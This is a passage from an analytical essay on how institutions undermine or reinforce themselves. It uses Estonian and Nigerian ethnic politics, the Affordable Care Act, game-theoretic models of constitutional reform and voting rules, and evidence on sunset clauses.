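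Ethnic Estonians, by contrast, do not vote as a bloc. In November 2026 no party had the support of more than 25 per cent of them. The forecast is mainly about young Russian-speakers, and the polls are of little help there. They show the Social Democrats leading among voters under 35, but that result combines both ethnic groups.

### The war in Ukraine

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, an outside event, seems to have pushed identity and voting in Estonia in opposite directions.

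Katri Raik, a former mayor of Narva, says that after the war began people started to stress that they were Russian-speaking Estonians, because being Russian seemed to imply a link with the regime in Moscow. The number of Russians fell by about 2,000 a year between 2018 and 2021, then by almost 7,500 in 2021 and by nearly 11,000 in both 2023 and 2024. These figures fit her account, though not perfectly, because the first large drop came before the invasion. The 2021 census may have altered that year's count. The war probably sped up a process that had already begun.

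It also preceded two large changes in policy. In December 2022 the government passed a law to phase out teaching in Russian by 2030. London Review of Books' *Do you speak Estonian* reports that over 90 per cent of ethnic Estonians support the law, while UN experts say it breaches minority rights and a local organisation calls it forced assimilation. In March 2025 parliament amended the constitution to take the local vote from residents who are citizens of countries outside the European Union, including roughly 80,000 Russian citizens. The local elections that October were also the last in which stateless residents could vote. Estonia had just over 60,000 of them, according to the Russian-language broadcaster Радио Свобода's *"Русский вопрос" и экономика. Поражение правящих партий в Эстонии* (2025).

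Greif and Laitin imagined Russian-speakers learning Estonian because it benefited them. Children whose schools teach only in Estonian do not have that choice. If they grow up fluent, the forecast will seem to have come true, although parliament will have caused much of the change. Similarly, the minority's local vote has shrunk because some people lost the right to vote, so the decline does not show whether their loyalties had changed.

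Ethnic voting may still partly explain the laws. Isamaa called for an end to voting by non-citizens on grounds of national security, but the *London Review of Books* article attributes the campaign to electoral advantage. The Centre Party depended on Russian-speakers, so its rivals had a reason to remove some of them from the rolls. On that reading, the ethnic divide helped produce the change, and the war provided the opportunity. The dates alone are not enough to determine how much each contributed.

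Both measures angered Russian-speakers, and many journalists expected them to vote in large numbers in 2025. But turnout in Ida-Viru was the lowest in the country, at 53.5 per cent compared with 59.3 per cent nationally, according to the newspaper Деловые ведомости's *День выборов. В Таллинне победила Центристская партия, EKRE не прошла* (2025).

Anger at the loss of the vote cannot explain all of the return to the party either. The Centre Party's support among other ethnicities had already reached 58 per cent four months before the amendment, when parties were still debating it. The party had changed its strategy earlier. In September 2023 its members chose Mihhail Kõlvart, the Russian-speaking mayor of Tallinn, as leader over Tanel Kiik, a former health minister. Kramer interpreted this as the party turning back to Russian-speaking voters.

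Greif and Laitin left out this mechanism. A party that depends on a minority's votes has reason to keep that minority voting along ethnic lines, even as many of its members learn the majority's language. Ethnic voting in Estonia may therefore be undermining itself through assimilation while reinforcing itself through party competition.

### Nigeria's demands for new states

Nigeria's 2023 presidential election only partly supports the forecast. Peter Obi, who is Igbo, won all five states in the mainly Igbo south-east, and Bola Tinubu, who is Yoruba, won four of the six in the mainly Yoruba south-west. But Obi also won Lagos, in the south-west, and Tinubu became president with the help of several northern states. State results cannot show how each group voted, since many Igbo live in Lagos.

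Demand for new states has not faded. By October 2025 a committee of the National Assembly had 55 proposals for new states and 278 for new local governments, according to Premium Times' *Constitution Review*. The committee agreed to create six states, one in each of the country's six zones, which would bring the total to 42. By December 2026 the number of proposals for new states had reached 56, but the committee had still not decided where to put the new states, according to *New States in Nigeria* (Yusuf, 2026). The House of Representatives had meanwhile passed a bill for state police forces and postponed the other constitutional amendments, according to *House of Reps Finally Passes State Police Bill, Video Emerges* (Dada, 2026).

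Nigeria still has the 36 states it had in 1996. Under its 1999 constitution, a new state needs a request from two thirds of the area's elected representatives, a two-thirds majority in a local referendum, and the approval of a majority of the existing states and two thirds of each federal chamber. Groups still ask for new states, which suggests that a state is still worth having. But the process Greif and Laitin described, in which a group gained its own income by claiming a separate identity, has produced no new state for thirty years.

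Many of the proposals would also divide the large ethnic groups. Legit.ng's *Year-in-Review* lists bills that passed a second reading in 2025 to create Ibadan and Ijebu states from parts of two Yoruba states, Tiga from part of Kano in the north, and Orlu in the south-east. Supporters of an Ijebu state pointed to the area's history and economic importance. Federal money therefore gives people a reason to claim any local differences, not only ethnic ones. If the people of Ibadan and Ijebu came to think of themselves as separate peoples, the ethnic mix would change, contrary to the forecast. Greif and Laitin did recognise such divisions, noting that factions of the old Yoruba party had represented different ancestral cities.

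### Scoring the forecast

Greif and Laitin wrote that Estonia's ethnic cleavage would decline "in the longer term", but they gave no date and did not specify how to measure it, so the forecast as a whole cannot be scored. If Russian-speakers still voted as a bloc in 2040, a defender could argue that the decline needed more time.

Russian-speakers in Estonia are assimilating, at least on paper, as Greif and Laitin expected in 2004. But their votes have not spread across parties, and Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine does not fully explain this, because the voting gap between them and ethnic Estonians was already about 40 points in 2021. Whether the gap had narrowed by then depends on how wide it was in 2004. Ethnic politics has persisted in Nigeria, as forecast, but that was easier to predict. A forecast of no change in either country would have been as accurate about Nigeria and, so far,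 more accurate about voting in Estonia.

Estonia's next parliamentary election, due in March 2027, could test the forecast more sharply if pollsters reported results for young and old Russian-speakers separately. Greif and Laitin's argument implies that the young should be much less attached to the Centre Party. This would be worth measuring soon, because the children now moving to Estonian-language schools will begin to vote in the 2030s. It will then be much harder to tell whether they assimilated because Estonian had prestige or because the law changed their schools.

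## Public policies that lose their own supporters

Nigeria's formula for sharing oil money gave small groups a reason to organise and demand states of their own. Political scientists call this policy feedback, meaning that an existing law or programme affects later politics and, through politics, its own future. They usually study it through histories and opinion surveys rather than game theory.

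Most of their cases are self-reinforcing. After the American Civil War, Congress paid pensions to Union veterans. As the pensions grew, more veterans joined the Grand Army of the Republic, which then set up a committee in Washington to lobby on pensions. But politicians also used the pensions as party patronage, and the scheme's corrupt reputation later weakened support for a general old-age pension.

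A law's survival depends on the politicians who could repeal it. The Massachusetts speed limit remains in force despite widespread disobedience, and a law that everyone obeys can still be repealed. In Greif and Laitin's terms, a law is self-enforcing while enough of these politicians do better by leaving it alone, and it undermines itself if its effects give them reasons to vote against it.

### Losses, fears and alternatives

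Jacobs and Weaver (2014), in *When Policies Undo Themselves*, describe three ways a policy can undermine its own support in a democracy. In one, organised groups suffer losses they did not expect when the policy began. A group may have accepted the policy for its early benefits without allowing for later losses, or several policies may interact in ways that nobody predicted. In Grace Skogstad's study of European biofuels policy, for example, farmers, fuel manufacturers and environmental groups all supported biofuels at first. As the effects on land use and food prices became clearer, part of this coalition turned against the policy, and the European Union reduced its support for biofuels but did not end it.

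Politicians can also exploit voters' loss aversion, the tendency to mind losing something more than they would value gaining it. Opponents of a policy can win votes by telling people what it will take from them, even if more people gain than lose. In 1988 the US Congress added protection against the cost of serious illness to Medicare, the public health insurance programme for the elderly. The elderly had to pay for this themselves, and richer ones faced large, visible charges at once, while many benefits came later. According to *Unraveling from Within?* (Oberlander and Weaver, 2015), even people who would have gained were confused by the financing and opposed the law. Congress repealed most of it the following year.

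The third mechanism is a growing range of alternatives. Once a policy is well established, politicians usually consider only small adjustments to it. If these repeatedly fail, dissatisfied groups have a reason to fund a search for something different. Jacobs and Weaver expect the search to go further where experts work for rival organisations than where a small, close-knit group controls the subject.

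Oberlander and Weaver list conditions that make the other two mechanisms stronger. Losers threaten a policy most when they are already organised, feel entitled to what they had before, and begin to lose out soon after it passes, while those who gain are scattered. Opponents also benefit when the law has a weak point they can attack in court. Fear of loss spreads further when prominent politicians can win elections by stirring it up.

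### The early losers from the Affordable Care Act

Democrats passed the Affordable Care Act in 2010 to extend health insurance to millions of Americans who had none. The law expanded Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes, and set up exchanges where people could buy private insurance with subsidies based on their income. It barred insurers from refusing people who were already ill. It also required most people to have insurance or pay a penalty, which was meant to bring healthy people into the exchanges. However, most of those who stayed uninsured were exempt from the penalty.

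Supporters of the Affordable Care Act expected it to become popular as people received its benefits, as Medicare had. They brought some attractive parts forward, such as letting young adults stay on their parents' insurance until 26, and delayed some unpopular ones. The main expansion of coverage began in 2014, and within a year the number of uninsured people had fallen by about 9 to 12 million. Yet in March 2015, 47 per cent of Americans opposed the law and 40 per cent favoured it, and opinion had barely changed in five years.

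Oberlander and Weaver attribute this partly to losses caused by the law itself. Obama had promised that people who liked their insurance plan could keep it. In late 2013, insurers cancelled many plans that people had bought for themselves. Only about 5 per cent of Americans had such insurance, and many of them could get subsidised cover on the exchanges, but some were left worse off. The uproar forced the administration to let states extend the old plans. In the same months, the federal government's enrolment website kept failing, which seemed to confirm what opponents had said about the law.

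The Affordable Care Act's beneficiaries were harder to organise than Medicare's. Medicare has one clear group of beneficiaries, who know where their benefits come from. The Affordable Care Act helped different groups in different ways at different times, and many uninsured people did not know what it offered them. Elderly people received new benefits, but opponents drew more attention to the roughly half a trillion dollars that the law would save over ten years by slowing the growth of Medicare payments.

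Rising premiums also affected some people much more than others. People with subsidies paid a set share of their income for a standard plan and the government covered the rest, so higher premiums cost them little. The subsidies stopped at four times the federal poverty line, about $47,000 for a single person in 2015, and people just above that cutoff paid the full increase. This relatively small group bore much of the cost when insurers raised premiums sharply for 2017 and 2018.

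Higher premiums could have destroyed the exchanges by driving out the healthiest buyers first. Suppose five buyers expect medical costs of $2,000, $4,000, $6,000, $8,000 and $10,000 a year, and each will pay up to $1,000 more than that for insurance. If the insurer charges the average cost, $6,000, the two healthiest buyers leave. The average cost of those remaining is $8,000, and when the premium rises to match it, the next buyer leaves. The premium then rises to $9,000, and only the two sickest remain. A $3,000 penalty for going without insurance would keep all five in the market at a premium of $6,000. So would a $3,000 subsidy for each buyer, though it would cost the government $15,000 in total.

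The exchanges could therefore have undermined themselves in almost exactly Greif and Laitin's sense. The mix of buyers is a quasi-parameter, because each person's decision slightly alters it. But the subsidies covered the premium increases for most buyers, so the exchanges lasted.

### Why repeal failed in 2017

Republicans won the presidency and both houses of Congress in 2016 after promising for years to repeal the Affordable Care Act. In July 2017 their last repeal bill of that summer failed in the Senate by 49 votes to 51, with three Republicans voting against it.

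Oberlander and Weaver wrote in early 2015 that repealing the Affordable Care Act would become harder with time, even if a Republican won the presidency, because more people would have insurance to lose and hospitals and insurers would come to depend on the income. They also noted that Republicans had no credible alternative that would not make many people worse off. Both points mattered in 2017, when Republicans could not agree on a replacement that would avoid taking insurance away from 20 million or more people. More alternatives had been proposed by then, but none that enough senators could accept.

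Before 2014, people with insurance feared what they would lose under the Affordable Care Act. By 2017, people insured under the law feared what they would lose if it were repealed, and Democrats rather than Republicans could win votes by stirring up fear of loss. Loss aversion therefore tends to work against a new policy while people compare it with what they had before, but to protect it once they rely on it.

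The polls fit this explanation. In surveys by KFF, a health research organisation, supporters have generally outnumbered opponents since 2017, and by 2024 about six in ten people viewed the law favourably. People had been receiving the benefits since 2014 with little effect on overall opinion, so the threat of losing them probably did more to raise support than the benefits alone. However, support also began to rise as Donald Trump took office, and some people may have warmed to the law because he opposed it.

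Congress did not repeal the law, but Congress and the courts changed it a good deal. The table shows what happened to five of the provisions that Oberlander and Weaver identified as sources of opposition.

| Provision | Main opponents | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty for going without insurance | Much of the public | Congress cut it to zero from 2019 |
| 40 per cent tax on expensive health plans | Labour unions | Congress repealed it in 2019, before it took effect |
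| Tax on medical devices | Device manufacturers | Congress repealed it in 2019 |
| Expert board to limit Medicare spending | Republicans, who said it would ration care | Congress abolished it in 2018, before it had any members |
| Penalty for larger employers that offer no insurance | Business groups | Still in force |

Oberlander and Weaver distinguished costs that might bring down the whole law, such as the penalty for individuals, from costs that would mostly threaten the provision imposing them, such as the tax on expensive plans. Congress later removed both, and the rest of the law survived. Removing these provisions may have protected it, since organised opponents had less left to fight about. But it also left less money to pay for the law and one fewer means of keeping healthy people insured.

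### The subsidies that ended in 2025

In 2021 Congress increased the Affordable Care Act's insurance subsidies and removed the income cut-off at four times the poverty line. The changes were for two years at first, and Congress later extended them to the end of 2025. Nobody had to pay more than 8.5 per cent of income for a standard plan. Sign-ups through the exchanges doubled, from about 12 million for 2021 to about 24 million for 2025.

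Rising enrolment helped the law by adding voters with a stake in it, but it also raised the cost of continuing the larger subsidies. In the autumn of 2025, Democrats refused to pass a spending bill that did not extend the subsidies, and the federal government shut down for 43 days. The Senate rejected an extension in December, and the subsidies still lapsed at the end of the year. Some House Republicans voted for an extension in January 2026.

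The income cut-off for subsidies then returned. Suppose a single person earned $64,000, just above the cut-off, and a standard plan cost $9,000. She had to pay the full price, instead of the $5,440 at most that she would have paid with the larger subsidies. About 23 million people signed up for 2026, roughly a million fewer than the year before. The number insured may have fallen by more, because some people who sign up never pay a premium.

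Who has to assemble the votes matters more than how many people have something to lose. Fear of loss saved the Affordable Care Act in 2017, when opponents needed a majority to repeal it. It did not save the law's larger subsidies in 2025, because they would end if Congress did nothing and supporters needed 60 votes in the Senate to extend them.

Republicans also reduced the Affordable Care Act's reach without repealing it. In July 2025 they passed a requirement that many adults covered by the Medicaid expansion work, study or volunteer to keep their insurance, starting by 2027. This is poor evidence that the law undermined itself, because the change came from opponents who had wanted to shrink it from the beginning.

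### Losing power and legitimacy together

The Affordable Care Act was unpopular for years while more people came to depend on it. Ferrara (2022), in *The Development of Political Institutions*, describes institutions that decline more completely, losing both power and legitimacy (people's belief that the institution is right and proper). He adopts Greif and Laitin's idea of self-undermining but makes non-compliance central to it.

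In one sequence, power or money shifts away from those who benefit from an institution, and people it disadvantages begin to disobey. The institution then yields less for its supporters, who have fewer means to reward compliance and punish disobedience, so more people disobey. In the other, people come to think the institution unfair or ineffective and comply less. It then works worse, which confirms their low opinion of it. The two sequences can reinforce each other. Rulers who can no longer count on willing obedience have to spend more on enforcement, which angers the people they police and may divide the rulers' supporters over the cost.

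Ferrara thinks people are slow to withdraw their support because they tend to make excuses for arrangements they have long accepted. They change their minds more readily when those around them do, and when they see clear evidence that an institution has broken its promises. The cancelled insurance plans provided such evidence, because opponents could set insurers' cancellation letters beside the president's words.

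The states' response to the law also resembled the start of Ferrara's spiral. In 2012 the Supreme Court in effect made the Medicaid expansion optional, and 22 states had rejected it by early 2015. The law therefore covered fewer people than intended, and its failures in those states gave critics more to complain about. But by 2025 only ten states were still holding out, because federal money covered most of the cost and hospitals wanted the income. This reversal fits Ferrara's argument that decay is neither inevitable nor irreversible.

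Ferrara's account mostly explains the later part of a decline. In Greif and Laitin's theory, people comply faithfully while the effects of their compliance weaken the institution. In Ferrara's, people who have already stopped complying do the damage, and an outside event may have first led them to stop. The two theories could describe successive stages of a decline, much as an eroding benefit could precede the cascade of rule-breakers in DellaPosta, Nee and Opper's model. Unlike that model, Ferrara's account does not specify how much disobedience an institution can absorb before disobedience begins to spiral.

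### Organised losers and the missing threshold

Quasi-parameters drift largely unnoticed, but in politics the losers from a change often notice it quickly, with help from lobbyists. Policy scholars therefore have a better account of who brings about change. The medical device industry's loss, about $29 billion over ten years, was small relative to the whole law, but the industry was organised and its tax was easy to remove. The wealthy merchants who moved Florence away from collective liability for debt were losers of the same kind, though Greif's model of the system does not include them.

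In the eroding game, cooperation either holds or ends, but policy scholars also consider partial change. Congress can, for example, repeal one tax, delay another and leave the rest of a law alone, so a policy may lose its least popular parts and grow stronger.

Policy scholars have not said how much undermining is enough to bring down a policy. Oberlander and Weaver argue that a policy produces self-reinforcing and self-undermining feedback at once and that the balance between them matters, but they give no way of weighing a cancelled plan against a new enrolment. Without a way to weigh them, a scholar can explain any outcome afterwards. If the Affordable Care Act had been repealed in 2017, the cancellations and the premiums would have seemed decisive.

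Suppose a senator who votes to repeal a health insurance law gains 6 points of support from his own party's voters and loses 2 points for every 1 per cent of his state's population who would lose insurance. He benefits from voting for repeal only if fewer than 3 per cent would lose it, so every new enrolment makes the law safer. If stronger party feeling raised the reward to 10 points, the threshold would rise to 5 per cent, and the law might be repealed although nothing about it had changed. Researchers could estimate these numbers from votes and polls, and could then say before a vote whether the law was close to the threshold.

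Partisan polarisation is also the main reason to doubt that the Affordable Care Act undermined itself much. Oberlander and Weaver say its importance in keeping the conflict going is hard to overstate. Republicans opposed the law before it had any effects and would have attacked it even if the website had worked. On this reading, the law's failings gave its opponents better arguments but did not create the opposition.

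### How often researchers have shown it

Survey research has tested part of this argument. Lawrence Jacobs and Suzanne Mettler interviewed the same Americans repeatedly between 2010 and 2014 for *When and How New Policy Creates New Politics*, a study of the Affordable Care Act. They tested whether burdens such as taxes, and not only benefits, produce feedback, and whether partisanship can cancel it out. They found that the law's effects and political loyalties pulled opinion in different directions. William Hobbs and Daniel Hopkins later found that different parts of the law moved different groups in opposite directions, and that these effects roughly offset one another. This would explain why total support stayed flat for so long, and it means that a policy can produce feedback even when its total support does not change.

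Scholars have become more cautious about policy feedback. Some policies never take hold, and others weaken themselves. Patashnik and Zelizer (2013) argue that a reform's power to reshape politics is conditional and contested, and that the coalition behind it may break up after it passes. Galvin and Thurston make a similar point in *The Democrats' Misplaced Faith in Policy Feedback* about politicians who expect a good programme to create its own supporters.

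Nobody seems to have counted how many policies have undermined themselves, and the existing research would make such a count difficult. Hong and Mei reviewed 183 journal articles on policy feedback and found that more than half did not trace the full loop from a policy to its political effects and back to the policy. A study that stops at public opinion can show that a policy made people angry, but not that their anger changed the policy. Hong and Mei conclude that research on both self-reinforcing and self-undermining effects is still at an early stage.

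Even a study that follows the whole loop has to separate the policy's effects from the conditions that produced it. If a strong road lobby wins a fuel tax reserved for highways, and the country later spends heavily on highways, the tax may have locked in the spending, or the lobby may simply have remained strong. The same problem arises when a policy declines. Oberlander and Weaver say that self-undermining feedback is rarely enough on its own to change a policy, because the losers usually have to wait for sympathetic politicians to win power. A convincing case would need a policy that lost support because of its own effects while its opponents' strength stayed about the same. The Affordable Care Act cannot provide one, because it passed just as American parties were becoming more opposed to each other.

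## What happens when people foresee the change

Industries that stood to lose money under the Affordable Care Act could foresee their losses by reading the bill. Greif's theory of erosion, by contrast, is about people who weaken an institution by complying with it and do not notice. If players in the eroding game foresaw the erosion, they might never start cooperating. Some economists have built theories around people who choose an institution knowing that their choice will change who has power over the next one.

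### Why patient rulers block a reform they would like

In *Political Economy in a Changing World*, Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin assume that an institution changes whenever a group has the power to change it and expects to be better off, counting both the present and the future. Who has power depends on the institution, so a group that can make one change may have no say over the next.

Their standard example, from the lecture slides *Dynamics and Stability of Political Systems*, is a simple story about extending the vote. A ruling elite likes constitutional monarchy best, then absolute monarchy, then democracy. The middle class likes democracy best and absolute monarchy least. The elite decides what happens under absolute monarchy, and the middle class decides under the other two.

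Suppose absolute monarchy is worth 6 a period to the elite, constitutional monarchy 10 and democracy 2. If the elite grants a constitution, it receives 10 in the first period. The middle class then has control and moves to democracy a period later, so the elite receives 2 in every period after that. With a discount factor of δ, keeping absolute monarchy is worth 6/(1 − δ). The elite reforms if

10 + 2δ/(1 − δ) > 6/(1 − δ).

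Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 10 − 8δ > 6, which means δ < 0.5.

| Discount factor | Value of keeping absolute monarchy | Value of granting a constitution |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 8.6 | 10.9 |
| 0.5 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| 0.7 | 20.0 | 14.7 |
| 0.9 | 60.0 | 28.0 |

An elite with a discount factor above 0.5 therefore keeps absolute monarchy, although both groups would rather live under a constitution. The middle class could promise to stop at a constitution, but once in control it would gain by breaking the promise, and the elite could no longer punish it. Acemoglu raised the same problem of trust about compensating the powerful for giving up a privilege.

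The elite in the slides' example could have the government it likes best tomorrow, but it holds back because of what would follow. The slides call it a naive insight that an arrangement lasts because the people who could change it prefer it to the alternatives.

The result depends on how sure the elite is about what will follow. Suppose that in each period after the first, the middle class establishes democracy with probability q. Compared with not reforming, the elite gains 4 a period while the constitution lasts and loses 4 a period afterwards, so it reforms if δ is below 1/(1 + q). An elite with a discount factor of 0.8 would grant a constitution if it put the chance of democracy in each period at less than one in four. If it was wrong and democracy was certain to come a period later, it would get a total of 18 instead of 30.

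An elite may thus grant a constitution either because it is impatient or because it is mistaken, and for a while an observer could not tell which. The impatient elite, with a discount factor of 0.3, knows that it will lose control and accepts this, while the mistaken one expects to keep most of its position. Only the mistaken elite has the ignorance that Greif and Laitin describe.

Foresight also changes the effect of an outside shock. An elite with a discount factor of 0.7 would normally refuse to reform. But if a revolt makes absolute monarchy worth nothing to the elite for one period, holding on through the revolt is worth 14 and granting a constitution is worth 14.7, so the elite grants one. The middle class then moves on to democracy, and the elite cannot return to absolute monarchy when the country calms down. A neighbouring country with the same two groups and preferences, but no revolt,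 would still have its absolute monarch.

In *Institutional Change and Institutional Persistence*, Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin (2020) use "path-dependent change" to describe how later changes depend on earlier ones. They think most institutions, unlike the patient elite's, are constantly changing, and that past choices influence the direction they take and how they respond to shocks.

The example leaves out much that a real ruler would consider, such as the possibility that refusing reform may make a revolt more likely, which would lower the value of holding on. It is also hard to test, because nobody records a ruler's discount factor, and a ruler may refuse reform simply out of dislike for it. Still, it shows that foresight can keep an institution in place as well as bring one down.

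### Voting rules that people would vote to keep

Acemoglu and his colleagues take as given who holds power under each form of government. In *Choosing How to Choose* (Barbera and Jackson 2000), who holds power depends on the voting rule, which is the number of votes a proposal needs to pass. In the simplest version of the model, the group uses its current rule to decide whether to replace that rule. A rule is self-stable if no other rule could win enough votes under it to take its place.

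Members vote on the rule, each knowing only how likely she is to favour change when a proposal comes up. Once everyone knows which side she is on, changing the rule is pointless, because those who want the proposal either already have enough votes to pass it or have too few to lower the number required.

A group of ten might have six reformers, who want change 99 per cent of the time, and four cautious members, who want it 1 per cent of the time. If only three people back a proposal, they are almost certainly all reformers, and any one reformer has slightly less than an even chance of being among them. If four back it, her chance is nearly two in three. A reformer would therefore like proposals to need four votes to pass, and by the same reasoning a cautious member would like them to need eight.

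Under majority rule a proposal needs six votes, so the six reformers can lower the requirement to four. But then the four cautious members have enough votes to raise it to eight, and the reformers, with only six votes, cannot lower it again. The only self-stable rules in this group are those requiring seven or eight votes.

Barbera and Jackson test only whether a rival rule would win the next vote, not what would happen after that. By my reckoning from their figures, the reformers' chance of being on the winning side is about 95 per cent under majority rule, 99 per cent when four votes are enough, and 1 per cent when eight are needed. The reformers would therefore gain very little by moving to the four-vote rule, and would lose nearly all of that chance when the next move led to the eight-vote rule. Reformers who saw this would keep majority rule, much as the patient elite keeps absolute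 monarchy. A rule that is not self-stable can therefore survive among people who look two steps ahead.

Some groups have no self-stable rule. Barbera and Jackson give the example of five people, three of whom have an even chance of wanting change, while the other two have chances of 3/8 and 3/16. The first three want proposals to need two votes, the fourth wants three votes and the fifth wants four. Under majority rule, the first three lower the requirement from three votes to two. Two votes are then enough to change the rule, so the other two members raise the requirement back to three.

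Such trouble comes from differences between members, not from how much change they want. If all members are equally likely to want change, majority rule is the natural choice, even when each wants it only one time in a hundred, because each member is more likely to be on the larger side of any proposal than on the smaller one.

Barbera and Jackson's model gives a reason why most constitutions are harder to amend than ordinary laws are to pass. In any group, majority rule for ordinary business is self-stable if changing it requires everyone's agreement, because somebody always objects to raising or lowering the threshold. Requiring two thirds for amendments is not always enough, because eleven reformers in a group of sixteen have the votes to lower the threshold for ordinary business below a majority.

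California had the reverse arrangement. School bonds needed two thirds of the vote, but a ballot proposition to change that requirement needed only a simple majority. In 2000, Proposition 39 lowered the requirement to 55 per cent. It passed with 53.4 per cent of the vote, which would not have been enough to pass a school bond under either the old rule or the new one.

An amendment rule also has to be self-enforcing. Barbera and Jackson describe the US Senate as needing 60 votes to end debate on ordinary business and 67 to change its rules. In 2013 and 2017, a bare majority of senators voted to reinterpret the rules so that 51 votes could end debate on nominations. They did not need 67, because enough senators were willing to treat the reinterpretation as valid. Their model assumes that people abide by the amendment rule, so it cannot explain when they will stop.

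Barbera and Jackson's model has no mechanism that changes members' views either. They say only that a self-stable constitution should last a long time relative to how long a society's views stay the same. If the voting rule itself caused views to drift, theirs would become a model of self-undermining. Suppose the group of ten requires seven votes, so the six reformers lose almost every time, and years of blocked proposals turn one of the four cautious members into a reformer. The reformers now have seven votes and can lower the requirement to four, and the three remaining cautious members cannot raise it again. A requirement of eight would have survived this shift, and people who foresaw it could have chosen eight at the start if the reformers had allowed it.

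### Planned revision and two kinds of erosion

In planned revision, people change an institution through a procedure they agreed on beforehand, such as an amendment rule, a review date, or a clause that ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. In foreseen erosion, people know that the way the institution works is weakening it, and they act on that knowledge without such a procedure. In unforeseen erosion, they keep complying because they do not know the institution is weakening.

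| Kind of change | What people do before it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Planned revision | Prepare for the date or the vote | Insurance subsidies that Congress enacted only until the end of 2025 |
| Foreseen erosion | Refuse to begin, leave early, add safeguards, or accept the loss for the sake of earlier gains | The elite that withholds a constitution |
| Unforeseen erosion | Carry on as usual until compliance no longer pays | The ignorant pair in the eroding game |

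A single institution can change from one kind to another. For example, once people discover erosion they had missed, they may write a review into the rules. An expiry date does not make a law self-undermining, because the date arrives regardless of how well the law has worked.

The elite could grant a constitution with an expiry clause, so that absolute monarchy would return after one period. But the middle class would be in control when the constitution was due to expire, and might not honour the clause. With a discount factor of 0.9, keeping absolute monarchy is worth 60 to the elite, a constitution that expires as agreed is worth 64, and one that leads to democracy is worth 28. The elite would grant such a constitution only if it was at least 89 per cent sure that the middle class would honour the clause.

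Congress can rely on its own expiry dates because people accept that a lapsed law has no force. Nobody has to give up control for an expiry date to work.

### Whether expiry clauses lead to revision

From the 1970s, many US states adopted expiry clauses, usually called sunset laws. According to the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, legislative staff or state auditors typically review an agency every four to twelve years, collecting data and interviewing its senior employees. The threat of closure makes the legislature's veto believable and gives legislators influence over agencies that also listen to the governor and special interests.

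Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Effectiveness and of sunset legislation and review clauses*, which compares nine countries, likewise found that American sunset clauses serve mainly to control agencies and programmes, not to improve regulation generally. Some German states instead put a five-year limit on laws and regulations in general. Veit and Jantz's *Sunset Legislation als Instrument der besseren Rechtsetzung* (2011) describes the ideal, in which the clauses make officials and politicians regularly decide whether a regulation is still necessary.

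The best recent evidence on the results of sunset clauses comes from American states. Quandt's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws* summarises his 2025 study with T. Jones, which covers 1963 to 2022. According to the Cicero Institute's *New Research*, the study separates three things that earlier researchers had lumped together: clauses that apply to agencies, clauses that apply to rules, and reviews led by the executive. It compares states that adopted the clauses at different times, and compares adopting states with a weighted mixture of other states chosen to resemble them.

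Clauses that applied to agencies brought the most consistent gains, though the size and duration of those gains varied widely from state to state. Clauses that applied to rules helped only when legislators examined the rules seriously and a rule lapsed unless they voted to keep it. Quandt concludes that the dates become symbolic without a believable threat of expiry and a serious review.

This is indirect evidence on whether legislators choose revision or routine renewal. The study measures outcomes in states with the clauses, and these could improve because agencies behaved better for fear of a review, even if legislators renewed every agency unchanged. The clauses were also not randomly assigned, so states that took reviews seriously may have been better governed in other ways. The Cicero Institute, which calls the study the most rigorous test so far, employs Quandt as its chief economist.

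Few researchers have studied renewals. Bar-Siman-Tov (2018) noted that there were few empirical studies of how legislatures use temporary laws, despite a growing theoretical literature that praises them as a way to experiment. The OECD's *Better Regulation Practices across the European Union* reports that evaluating regulations after they take effect remains relatively undeveloped among its member countries. If nobody has evaluated a law by the time it expires, legislators have little to guide them except their previous vote.

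Some of the surveillance powers in the USA Patriot Act became permanent, and others lapsed. In 2001 Congress set sixteen of them to expire at the end of 2005. In 2006 it made fourteen permanent and set a new expiry date for the other two, which it then extended several times. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, revealed that the government was using one of the two to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. When the two powers next came up for renewal, in 2015, Congress renewed them but ended the bulk collection. In 2020 the House and Senate could not agree on terms for another renewal, and both powers lapsed.

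For twelve years, the expiration dates mostly led to renewal. Congress made substantial revisions only after outsiders learned what the law was doing. The expiration date helped, because members who wanted changes could refuse to vote for renewal without them. The insurance subsidies ended because their supporters in Congress, though they understood exactly what was at stake, did not have the votes to extend them.

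Renewing a law without reviewing it can be reasonable from a legislator's point of view. Suppose a serious review costs 3 units, and legislators think it has a one in five chance of finding a fault that would be worth 10 units to fix. The expected benefit is only 2, so they renew the law without a review. If the law's own effects gradually raise the chance of a fault to two in five, the expected benefit rises to 4 and a review becomes worthwhile. But legislators who have not looked still believe the chance is one in five, so they still do not review the law. An expiry clause therefore deals with unforeseen erosion only if somebody has to examine the law whether or not it seems to need it. The same caution applies to the review clauses in some recent AI laws.

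### Telling foresight from ignorance

Ignorance is a more plausible explanation for slow, indirect changes than for losses that an organised group is watching for. Foresight also has little effect unless people share it, as in the eroding game with one informed player.

The timing of a change gives some evidence of whether people foresaw the erosion, because those who foresee it act before complying stops being worthwhile and those who do not foresee it act afterwards. The older families of Venice restricted the Great Council while they still had the votes, and the Italian cities that agreed in 1279 to abolish collective liability did so while creditors were still using it. Both groups seem to have noticed the erosion, but they may have done so only after the damage had begun, which would place them between the two accounts.

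Genoa is harder to classify. In Greif's explanation of the years before 1154, the clans turned down trading privileges, showing much the same foresight as the patient elite. Yet the privileges they acquired after 1154 made the war of 1164 worth fighting. The clans may have believed that the emperor's threat would last, or they may have expected it to end and thought ten years of income worth a war. The list of privileges is consistent with both explanations.

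The rules that kept clans from winning over the podestà show that the Genoese foresaw that danger. They may also have foreseen the danger of the clans' arms. They made no comparable rule against arms, but nobody had the power to disarm every clan at once. People who take no precautions against a danger may have failed to foresee it or been unable to prevent it, and only what they wrote or said at the time would show which.

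People's reactions to news are a better test of whether they foresaw a change than their precautions are. Publishing a fact about an institution should not change people's behaviour if they had already taken it into account, but may change it abruptly if they had not known it. Congress's response to Snowden's disclosures suggests that voters and many members had not known about the surveillance programme, though the intelligence committees, which had been briefed on it, probably had. Historians could apply the same test to a census, an audit or a leaked report.

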